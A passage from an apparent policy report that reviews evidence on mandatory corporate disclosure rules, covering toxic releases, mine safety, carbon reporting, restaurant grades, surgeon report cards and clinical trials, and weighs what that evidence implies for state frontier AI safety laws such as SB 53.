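Researchers can't easily tell what companies would have done without the rule. Most of the studies estimate this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose mines under a new rule cut their injuries from 100 a year to 80, while similar mines outside it went from 100 to 90. Researchers would attribute 10 of the 20 avoided injuries to the rule. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. Researchers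 will struggle to use this method for frontier AI, because only a handful of large developers exist and few similar companies fall outside the new laws.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires American factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, plant by plant, as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limit on releases, so a factory could emit as much as its permits allowed if it reported the amount.

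The EPA first published the figures in June 1989. In a 1995 study of the press and stock market reaction, James Hamilton found that companies in the Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, beyond what wider market movements would explain. He also found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher releases. In *Information As Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen furthest went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. In later years, share prices fell most for companies whose pollution had worsened relative to other companies.

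This looks like a complete action cycle, although the companies with the largest share-price falls may also have had the most waste to cut or the most to fear from future regulation. There is less evidence that other people responded to the data. The EPA documented more than 40 cases in which people used it to improve the environment, but even a large decline in reported releases raised house prices by no more than 0.5 per cent.

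Reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, and only three states and the District of Columbia reported an increase. This decline made the Inventory famous and encouraged states to pass similar laws. There is still dispute about how much releases actually fell, and how much of that actual drop was due to disclosure.

Factories estimate most of their own releases, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure without changing the actual releases. De Marchi and Hamilton compared the Inventory with readings from the EPA's air monitors in 2006 and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured concentrations. Companies can also move waste off-site instead of reducing it. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova found in 1998 that chemical companies that had lost market value cut releases at their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, and the total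 hardly changed.

Even if releases really fell, that would not prove that disclosure was the cause. Nobody had collected comparable figures before the Inventory began, and all the large factories in the covered industries started reporting at once, so there was no natural comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have reduced some of the same emissions. The Inventory provides good evidence that investors noticed the figures and that the worst-hit companies responded, but the 45 per cent figure is not an estimate of disclosure's effect. Reported releases fell for years under the full rules, which stayed in force until the EPA cut them back in 2006.

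### Putting known facts in front of readers

Researchers can isolate the effect of publicity more easily when a rule makes companies repeat information that is already public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created such a rule for mining. Federal inspectors already published the citations they issued to each mine, but the act also required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. These were mostly companies with publicly traded shares. Other owners didn't have to do this, although the same mine safety agency inspected their mines.

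Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared the two groups of mines in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*. According to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, they examined the reports of 151 registered owners and found that citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, relative to the other mines. Counting citations per inspection hour helps rule out the possibility that citations fell only because inspectors spent less time at the registered companies' mines.

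Investors were probably the readers who mattered. An early version of the paper, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, reports that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 per cent after it disclosed an imminent danger order, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. Inspectors issue these orders when conditions could kill or seriously injure someone before the mine can correct them. Anyone could have found the orders on the inspectors' website, but apparently few investors looked there.

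Christensen and colleagues also found signs that the mines became less productive. This makes the safety gains more believable, since slower, more careful work would produce less coal per hour. It also suggests the gains may not last, because the lost output is an ongoing cost to the mines.

The main weakness of the comparison is its timing. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, a listed company. If the disaster frightened listed owners more than private ones, some of the effect attributed to the disclosure rule would be due to the disaster. The 11 per cent is also an average over the period after the rule, so it does not show whether the effect grew or faded.

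The estimated effect was larger for drinking water. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to send customers an annual report listing contaminant levels and any violations of federal standards. Large utilities had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced total violations at the larger utilities by 30 to 44 per cent. Severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that tracks disclosure rules.

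Households can't change their water supplier, so these utilities were more likely trying to avoid complaints from residents and elected local officials than to keep customers. This matters for AI because the people most exposed to a catastrophe also aren't the ones choosing the product. But water residents had the advantage of a report about their own supplier, sent to their own address, while nobody receives a personal notice that an AI developer's safeguards have failed.

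The study covers only a few years after the reports began, and its estimate is again an average. Large and small utilities may also have followed different trends for other reasons, such as the money available for new treatment plants. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), who later examined violations nationwide, point out that the earlier study used data from only one state. The Transparency Policy Project found that the reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use, so the utilities' performance seems to have responded to fairly mediocre reports.

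### Greenhouse gases, with and without publicity

Since late 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) measures the response without relying on those reports, because the EU's emissions trading system required large factories to submit independently verified figures to a public register both before and after the British rule. The register listed emissions by site, so until the rule made companies report their totals, anyone who wanted a company's total had to work out which sites it owned and add them up.

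Downar and colleagues compared 24 British companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU between 2009 and 2018. They left out power stations because the UK introduced an extra carbon charge on electricity producers in the same year as the disclosure rule. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others, and their emissions per unit of production cost fell by about 13 per cent, so they weren't simply making less. They found no significant effect on gross margins or capital spending, which suggests that the companies had fairly cheap ways to cut emissions.

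The yearly estimates are less encouraging than the average cut of 8 per cent, which doesn't show how the effect changed over time. A gap opened between the two groups as soon as the rule began and lasted for the first two years, but then largely closed even though the rule was still in force. Downar and colleagues conclude that the effect was temporary.

The gap could have closed because the British companies got worse or because the comparison group improved. An EU directive required wider non-financial reporting from large companies from the 2017 financial year, which might have led the comparison group to improve. But the gap began to close in 2015 or 2016, so the directive is at most part of the explanation. With only 24 British companies, the yearly figures are also imprecise.

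The estimated cut in emissions depends heavily on how researchers treat factories that closed. Downar and colleagues reported a cut of 14 to 18 per cent in a 2020 draft. In the published version they excluded temporary and permanent closures because they thought the rule had probably not caused them. Treating every closure as a response to the rule would raise the estimate to roughly 24 to 26 per cent. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated that the same rule cut emissions by about 16 per cent, but they used figures that companies had reported voluntarily or that data firms had estimated.

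The American greenhouse-gas programme allows a comparison between confidential reporting and publication that is directly relevant to frontier AI. Industrial sites began measuring their emissions in 2010 and reported them to the EPA in 2011, but the agency published nothing until January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found no significant change in emissions when sites started to measure and report in private. After publication, emissions fell by 7.9 per cent compared with those of Canadian sites, which had been disclosing theirs since 2004.

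This result is a warning, though not a decisive one, about the confidential parts of the AI laws, such as the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Nobody had measured emissions at most American sites before 2010, so Tomar had to estimate them statistically, and the error in those estimates could have hidden a small response. The EPA was also collecting the figures mainly to inform possible future rules, and companies might take a confidential report more seriously if the office receiving it could act on it immediately.

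In this case, other polluters read the disclosures. The data covered individual boilers and furnaces, so a plant manager could see how rivals made the same product with less carbon. Differences in emissions within industries shrank by 20 to 31 per cent. When Tomar ranked sites using figures that managers could have seen at the time, the sites that looked dirtier than their rivals made larger cuts. A ranking based on newer, still unpublished data did not predict the cuts. This is good evidence that managers used the disclosures, because a general trend towards cleaner production should have shown up with either set of data.

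Managers seem to have cut emissions for political reasons. The effect was larger at sites whose senators supported climate action, and Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. If managers acted because they feared a stricter law, the effect could fade once they stopped expecting one, even with the disclosure rule still in place. Tomar's main estimate is an average, so it can't show whether that happened. The programme's future is now uncertain because the EPA proposed in 2025 to end most of it.

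### Pressure from workers and neighbours

Publicizing one company's penalty can deter others. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever it fined an employer at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local news outlets and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

The threshold created something close to an experiment. An employer facing a fine of $41,000 probably isn't much worse than one facing $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to study how publicity affected other workplaces, and found that they complied with the rules much better and had fewer injuries after OSHA publicised a violator. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

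Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. This is more hopeful than the finding on workplace chemical labels. A local story about a dangerous factory gives workers, and their union if they have one, something specific to raise with their employer.

Researchers normally learn about violations only when an inspector visits, and Johnson acknowledges in an appendix that a press release could change which workplaces get inspected. If inspectors chose safer workplaces after a press release, compliance would appear to improve even if it had not. Injuries also fell, so this is less likely to explain the whole result.

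The effect could also weaken without any change in OSHA's policy. In an article based on an interview with Johnson, the American Economic Association points to the decline of unions and local newspapers, which help press releases put pressure on companies. Social media might replace some of that pressure. For AI, the more immediate obstacle is that California will anonymise its yearly report on critical safety incidents. If nobody can connect an incident to a company, the company's employees and rivals have little to react to.

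Fracking, the practice of pumping fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas, drew pressure from outside the workforce. Many American states required operators to disclose information about their wells and the fluids they used. Because the states introduced these rules at different times, researchers can compare changes in water quality where a new rule applied with changes where none did. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon used salts characteristic of fracking waste to measure fracking's impact on rivers and other surface water, and found that the rules reduced it by 9 to 17 per cent. Operators also spilled less wastewater.

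Most of the improvement came from cleaner operation rather than less drilling. According to a summary of the 2025 version, the gains were greatest in places with more local media, civic activism and protest, as Bonetti and colleagues would expect if public pressure was driving them. The disclosures gave campaigners information they could use to organise, which might also explain why water quality improved even though operators reported on wells and fluids rather than on the salt in rivers.

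The researchers used water samples, so operators could not have produced the result by changing how they filled in a form. The timing of the rules is a more serious problem, because states chose when to adopt disclosure, often during wider arguments about fracking. An active protest movement might have led to both the rule and cleaner drilling, even if the rule had no effect. In an earlier version, Leuz, Bonetti and Michelon described the improvements as "significant and lasting" and put them at 9 to 14 per cent. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of an effect that lasted while a rule remained in force.

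### The dispute over restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success for disclosure, but also the one that has held up worst. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display in their windows, showing an A, B or C for hygiene. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospitalisations for foodborne illness fell by about 20 per cent. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 per cent to 83 per cent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

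The result was very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world introduced grades after its publication. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the finding on illness in 61 per cent of the debates it identified. Fung and his co-authors also took Los Angeles as their model case of a disclosure that people can easily use.

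Ho and colleagues found the problem while designing a grading system for Seattle and the surrounding county. They planned to test it with a randomised trial, but hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much from year to year that even a 20 per cent fall would have been hard to detect. They wondered why such a fall had been so easy to see in Los Angeles, so they extended the original study's hospital records, which ran from 1995 to 1999, to cover 1983 to 2009.

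The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when restaurants posted the first grade cards. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which had not had such a sharp outbreak, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grades.

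To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other counties in southern California, none of which had changed its grading policy. They still found almost the same fall in illness. This is called a placebo test because researchers look for an effect in places that never received the treatment.

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the statistics. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second check because restaurant hygiene should not affect them. They meant to take the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state and subtract the same figure for other digestive admissions. But their model wrongly assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and used southern California as the comparison, the effect of the grades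 disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They found that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have affected neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether one county's grades could have cut illness by a fifth throughout the region at once. Restaurants in other counties would have had to improve as much and as quickly as those that had to display the cards. The outbreak is a more plausible explanation, partly because the decline began before the grading did.

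Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so restaurants may have earned better grades without making anyone measurably healthier. They may have fixed the checklist items that had least to do with illness, or inspectors may have become more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. Similarly, an AI developer could get better at everything its safety framework describes without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

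### What the successful rules had in common

| Rule and study | Comparison | Estimated change | Who used the information | While the rule stayed in force | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxics Release Inventory: Hamilton; Konar and Cohen | Companies with larger and smaller share-price falls | Larger emission cuts by the worst-hit companies; reported total down more than 45% | Investors, journalists, campaigners | Reported releases fell for years | Self-estimated releases; no group outside the rule |
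| Mine-safety records: Christensen and colleagues | Mines with owners not registered with the SEC | Citations down 11%, injuries 13% | Investors | Average only | A mining disaster just before the rule |
| Drinking-water reports: Bennear and Olmstead | Smaller utilities with no duty to mail reports | Violations down 30–44% | Residents, probably through local politics | Average only | One state; large and small utilities differ |
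| Workplace press releases: Johnson | Fines just above and just below the threshold | One release equal to 210 inspections | Workers, local and trade press | Could weaken with unions and local news | Violations visible only at inspected sites |
| UK carbon reporting: Downar and colleagues | Listed companies elsewhere in the EU | Emissions down 8% | Not separately identified | Faded after two years | Only 24 companies under the rule |
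| US carbon reporting: Tomar | Canadian sites | Emissions down 7.9% | Rival plants, under political pressure | Average only | Emissions before 2010 estimated |
| Fracking disclosure: Bonetti and colleagues | Waters where no new rule applied | Water impact down 9–17% | Campaigners, local media | Held, according to an earlier version | States chose when to adopt |
| Restaurant grades: Jin and Leslie; Ho and colleagues | Rest of California, then southern California only | Illness down 20%, then no effect | Diners | Unclear | A salmonella outbreak before the rule |

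In most of these cases, the disclosure reached people who already had power over the company, and they didn't have to look for it. Mine-safety records appeared in documents that investors already read, and water reports came in the post. The American carbon data are an exception because they were on a government website, but plant managers had a professional reason to visit it. California requires developers to publish their frameworks on their own websites, and it is unclear whether anyone with influence over a developer will read them regularly.

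The successful rules also produced facts that people could compare. A mine with twice as many citations per inspection hour as its neighbour has an obvious problem. AI safety frameworks mostly describe procedures, and each developer sets its own thresholds, so readers can't compare them in the same way. The summaries of test results in transparency reports are easier to compare, but only if developers run similar tests.

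The disclosures often reported measurements that someone outside the company had made or checked. Federal inspectors wrote the mine citations and the workplace violations, and independent verifiers checked the European carbon figures. In these cases a system of regulation with penalties already existed, and the disclosure rule made its findings more visible. The Toxics Release Inventory relied on companies' own estimates, and it is the case where researchers are least sure how much changed. SB 53 resembles the Inventory because no state inspector tests the models. The AI laws may therefore have less effect than the 11 per cent fall in mine citations suggests.

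The companies could also respond in fairly ordinary ways, such as working more carefully in mines or copying a rival factory's process. Some of the safeguards a frontier developer describes are similarly routine, such as limiting who can copy a model's weights. But delaying a valuable release because of a worrying test result is a much larger sacrifice than anything these studies measured.

Every study measured something that occurs often, such as injuries, violations or carbon emissions. Frontier AI laws target catastrophes that may never have happened before, so researchers will have no yearly totals to compare. They will have to track changes in what developers do instead, such as how long they test a model before release or how often they hold one back.

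## When has mandatory disclosure failed, and would AI rules share the faults?

Some disclosure rules have worked, such as the one for mine-safety records, but others achieved little or did harm. Companies have raised a published score without improving what it measured, ignored their deadlines, published documents with almost nothing in them, or supplied information that nobody used. Under the state AI laws, companies are fairly unlikely to miss deadlines, at least for documents the public can see. Nearly empty documents and a lack of readers are bigger risks.

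### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery at each hospital, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise the hospitals that took the hardest cases would have looked the worst.

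Deaths among New York's bypass patients fell, and several researchers credited the state's "report cards" on surgeons. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that surgeons were choosing their patients differently. A surgeon can see that one patient's diabetes is more complicated than another's, even if both look the same in the state's data. A surgeon who declines the more complicated case gets a better score without operating any better. Even a perfectly fair adjustment for patients' risk might not remove the temptation, since a few unlucky deaths could send a surgeon to the bottom of the ranking. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

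To test this, they studied elderly people admitted with heart attacks, whom hospitals could not easily select because these patients nearly always get treatment at the hospital where they first arrive. They used about 1.8 million heart attack cases to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states between 1987 and 1994.

Bypass patients in the two states had become healthier as a group. Their hospital use in the year before surgery, a rough measure of illness, fell by about 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states, while heart attack patients showed no such fall. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to healthier people. Among sicker heart attack patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4 per cent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5 per cent. Deaths in this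 group rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

Dranove and colleagues also found fewer deaths when, like the earlier researchers, they looked only at people who had received a bypass. The published score improved while the sickest patients did worse.

The study covers at most the first four years of the report cards, and Dranove and colleagues warn that the long-run effect could be better if weak surgeons stopped operating or improved. They also found a benefit, in that more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. As a remedy, they suggested reporting on everyone with a particular illness instead of everyone who received an elective operation, because hospitals choose who gets the operation.

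The AI laws allow a similar kind of selection. Developers publish transparency reports on the models they choose to release, so a developer could keep a riskier model for its own research without hurting its public record. The state office would still receive a confidential summary of the internal risk. Developers currently have no official score to protect, so they have less reason to game the reports than the surgeons had. That would change if regulators ranked them on a standard test, because developers could then train their models to score well on it.

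### Trial results that never appeared

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug and medical-device trials to post summary results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Results are normally due within a year of collecting the final data for the trial's main outcome. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not enforce this requirement until a 2016 rule allowed it to issue fines.

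Many trial results are still missing. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46 per cent had summary results on the registry, and 19 per cent had no results anywhere five years after completion. The law did not apply to all of these trials. The paper cites a reporting rate of 77 per cent for trials under an American mandate and concludes that mandates seem to increase reporting even when nobody enforces the fines. Differences between the trials may explain some of the gap, but the British record also suggests that a legal duty matters. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90 per cent of the universities' trials with results due had none on the registry in October 2020. It counted only four of these as covered by American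 law, though a court ruling that year had probably brought in more.

Drug companies seeking approval for a product behaved very differently. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2014. Only 10 of the 101 trials that predated the reporting duty had results on the registry, while all 41 of the later trials did. The duty also seems to have made sponsors less likely to hide unfavorable results. Before it, they left unpublished or misleadingly described 17 of 29 trials without a positive result, compared with one of six afterwards.

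These companies probably reported because the FDA was deciding whether they could sell their drugs. Fear of fines can't explain their reporting, since it came before the 2016 rule made fines possible. In AI, the European Commission has comparable leverage because it can order a model's withdrawal, while California's officials depend more on fines and publicity.

Publicity should be enough to make developers post the public documents. With so few large developers, journalists and researchers would quickly notice a missing safety framework. Incident reports are harder to police. Researchers can count missing clinical trial results because sponsors register trials in advance, but nobody has a list of the AI incidents that developers should have reported.

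Even a posted result may be unreliable. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with journal articles for late-stage trials published in leading medical journals, and found at least one discrepancy in 74 per cent of the trials. The researchers could find these discrepancies only because each trial had two public accounts, whereas outsiders usually have only an AI developer's own account of its internal safeguards.

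### Published documents with little in them

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 requires retailers and manufacturers to disclose their standards on slavery and trafficking, so that shoppers can take them into account. This kind of rule is weak because a company can comply without doing anything about forced labour. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 explicitly let a company comply by stating that it had taken no steps.

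AI already has a similar case in California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53 that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly attributes the law's results to the bill's history. Supporters wanted Californians to know enough about an AI product's data to make informed purchases. After opponents objected, legislators changed the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary" and allowed developers to give general ranges for the amount of data.

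OpenAI responded with a short document saying it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google published a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers choose their data.

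Vagueness was the safest choice for these companies. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty, under California's general law on unfair competition, is at most $2,500 per violation. A detailed list of copyrighted books could help their authors bring a lawsuit that could cost the company far more. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

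SB 53 allows far larger fines, but it also gives large developers a reason to be vague, because the Attorney General can sue them for breaking any specific promise. A candid account of a weak safeguard could also become evidence in a lawsuit after an accident. Developers may still provide detail if their customers or staff demand it, but the law does little to reward them for it.

Companies can also comply by disclosing too much. Shen and colleagues note that after American law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because producers were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly warn that every new model might be dangerous. The warning would rarely be wrong, but readers would not learn which models to worry about.

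### Information that nobody uses

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the broadest case against mandatory disclosure. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in three states and reviewed research on subjects such as loans, medical consent and contract terms. They conclude that such rules regularly fail because too many things have to go right. Legislators must choose the right information, companies must provide it properly, and people must notice it, understand it and use it well. Summarizing their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

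They argue that people often don't want to make complicated decisions, or to read about them. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of the book, repeats its count of 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage closing. Even Richard Posner, a famously learned judge, admitted signing his home loan papers without reading them. Each new document also leaves people with less attention for the others.

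They mainly criticize standard disclosures to ordinary people dealing with specialists, such as borrowers facing lenders. Safety frameworks don't depend on that kind of reader. The average chatbot user doesn't need to study a plan for protecting model weights, as long as researchers, journalists or large customers do and can put pressure on the developer.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that expert readers can make disclosure work for everyone else. They argue that if there were enough such readers, companies would already provide the information to win their business. But the people most interested in AI safety plans are often not important customers, so without a law, a developer could easily ignore them.

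They also object that companies can give careful readers a better deal than everybody else. The cable company Comcast, for example, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration, but only if they found the clause and replied within 30 days. A developer can't divide the public this way when the risk is a catastrophe. If a researcher's criticism leads it to strengthen a safeguard against biological attacks, people who never read the framework are safer too.

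A harder objection to answer is that watchdogs rely more on their own tests than on company disclosures. Outside experts can test a released AI model, and they may learn more from that than from its transparency report. But they can't observe how a developer monitors a model it uses internally, or what happened when its staff raised concerns before a release. The disclosure duties are most useful where outsiders can't run their own tests.

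Shen and colleagues recommend writing AI disclosure rules to serve such intermediaries, including academics and nonprofit groups. But these intermediaries need money and staff, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act pays independent groups to read frameworks.

Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, gives a different reply in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. He points out that compiling a disclosure can prompt a company to review itself, and that certified financial reports probably reduce fraud. The falls in mine injuries and drinking-water violations are also hard to reconcile with Ben-Shahar and Schneider's general verdict. Bubb argues more convincingly that legislators should test each disclosure rule instead of presuming that all of them work or all of them fail. Restaurant grades illustrate the need for testing. In 2015 he contrasted their success in Los Angeles with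 their failure in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant got an A, but later research undermined the Los Angeles result.

Disclosure may also take the place of stronger regulation. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislators who have passed a disclosure law may consider the problem solved and avoid the harder work of designing something better. California passed SB 53 after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill, and New York dropped a mandatory audit from its own law. Both cases fit the argument, but disclosure may have been the most that could pass. Illinois went further and included an audit requirement.

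### Which of the three data-transparency fallacies apply to safety?

Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in policies on AI training data. They call the first a specification gap, meaning the required information could not achieve the rule's aim even if every company supplied it. AB 2013, for example, requires a developer to state whether its data include personal information. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on her medical records would need to search the data, and no current policy requires developers to allow that.

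Safety disclosure has a specification gap too. SB 53 states its aim more clearly than AB 2013 because it defines the catastrophes it is meant to prevent, but a description of a developer's procedures doesn't show how likely those catastrophes are. The required summaries of risk assessments give a better indication. Their value depends on whether the underlying tests would reveal a dangerous model, which readers often can't judge from a summary.

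An enforcement gap arises when nobody makes sure that companies disclose, or that their disclosures are accurate. Shen and colleagues give the example of American food labels, which many AI researchers have taken as a model. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the agriculture department later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

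They recommend that a disclosure law name a responsible agency, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation. The safety laws do better than AB 2013 at naming an agency, and New York's levy on large developers helps with funding. Verification is still the weak point. An inspector can send a carton of juice to a laboratory, but checking a company's claim about how staff responded to a worrying test result requires access to its people and records.

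Competitors might do some of the checking. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, accusing it of misleading consumers about the pomegranate juice in one of its drinks, while federal regulators were investigating POM's own health claims. Rival AI developers have the expertise to spot an implausible safety claim, but they may hesitate to challenge it in court if their own claims would then attract the same scrutiny.

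The third fallacy is an impact gap, in which even accurate disclosures don't change how developers behave. Readers may not understand the disclosures, or customers may have no better alternative. Shen and colleagues note that most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so someone who objects to that has few other models to choose from. Safety practices vary more, so customers have more choice, but they have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. The gap therefore applies at least as strongly to safety disclosure as to training data disclosure.

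### How far does evidence from other industries carry over?

The estimates from mines, factories and water utilities don't predict how much AI laws will reduce risk, because frontier AI differs from those industries in several ways that affect how long a change would last.

Because there are few frontier developers, a few specialists can read every framework, compare each new version with the last and name any developer that weakened its own. This helps a practice last as long as every developer keeps it. But developers will also notice if a rival cuts its safety tests after a repeal, so a sudden collapse becomes more likely once one of them stops. The small number of developers also makes the benefits of a law hard to prove, which leaves its supporters with weaker evidence when somebody proposes a repeal.

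Lasting change is less likely because catastrophes are rare. A mine that neglects safety will probably see more injuries within a year or two, which regularly reminds its managers why precautions matter. Suppose an AI safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A developer that abandons it still has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years, compared with 95 per cent if it keeps the safeguard. Managers could easily take five quiet years as proof that they never needed it. The enormous harm a catastrophe would cause doesn't fully offset its rarity as a reason for caution, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A serious accident or near miss could lead developers to keep precautions that no law requires, at least while people remember it.

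Developers and regulators also lack an agreed measure of catastrophic risk, whereas hospitals had death rates, even if these were imperfectly adjusted. Without one, a developer has no official score to game, but readers of its disclosures can't easily tell whether its safeguards are getting weaker. This makes a lasting effect less likely overall, because pressure on a developer after a repeal depends on somebody noticing the decline. An agreed measure would help, provided that independent testers updated it often enough to stop developers from preparing for the test questions.

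Developers replace their models within months, which gives them many chances to drop a precaution. If a developer releases four models a year, and at each release there is a 5 per cent chance that managers permanently drop a particular test, the test has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving five years. If a carmaker redesigns a model once in that time, with the same 5 per cent risk, the test has a 95 per cent chance of surviving. The risk at each release could fall as testing becomes routine, but rapid replacement probably still shortens the life of expensive tests designed for one model.

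Finally, the AI laws mostly require developers to disclose their procedures, while the mining and water rules disclosed results such as injuries and violations. Procedures are more likely to remain on paper after a law ends, since a company can keep a committee or a checklist at little cost, but their effect on risk is less likely to last because staff can follow the same steps with less care. Under the mining rules, a rise in injuries would appear in the disclosures even if the operator held as many safety meetings as before.

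## What did firms do after a disclosure rule was weakened or repealed?

Where good counts exist, most companies kept publishing for at least a year after a disclosure rule was repealed or weakened. Researchers have mostly counted reports, so it is much less clear whether companies kept any safer practices the rule had prompted. The evidence comes from four rule changes. Britain ended compulsory quarterly reporting in 2014, American officials backed away from enforcing a rule on conflict minerals in 2017, the EPA loosened the Toxics Release Inventory between 2006 and 2009, and the EU cut back sustainability reporting in 2025 and 2026.

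### Quarterly reports in Britain

From 2007, EU law required listed companies to publish a short statement between their half-yearly and annual reports. The statement had to explain important events and describe the company's finances in general terms, but it didn't have to include sales or profit figures. Critics believed frequent reporting made managers neglect long-term investment. In 2012 the economist John Kay, who was reviewing the stock market for the British government, recommended ending the requirement. The EU amended its law the next year, and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, dropped the requirement on 7 November 2014.

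Few UK companies stopped quarterly reporting at first when it became voluntary. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found that only 45 of the 471 companies in its sample had stopped by the end of 2015. People still cite this result as evidence that companies will keep reporting voluntarily. The law firm Jones Day (2026) repeated it after the SEC proposed in May 2026 to let American companies report every six months.

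The Investment Association, the trade body for British fund managers, found that far more companies had stopped quarterly reporting. Its *Public Position Statement* and *Quarterly reporting falls as companies focus on the long-term* (2017) give counts for the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, and the FTSE 250, the next 250.

| Who counted | Date | Companies | Stopped | Share |
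| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pozen and colleagues | End of 2015 | Sample of 471 | 45 | 10% |
| Investment Association | 5 October 2016 | FTSE 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Investment Association | 5 October 2016 | FTSE 250 | 139 | 56% |
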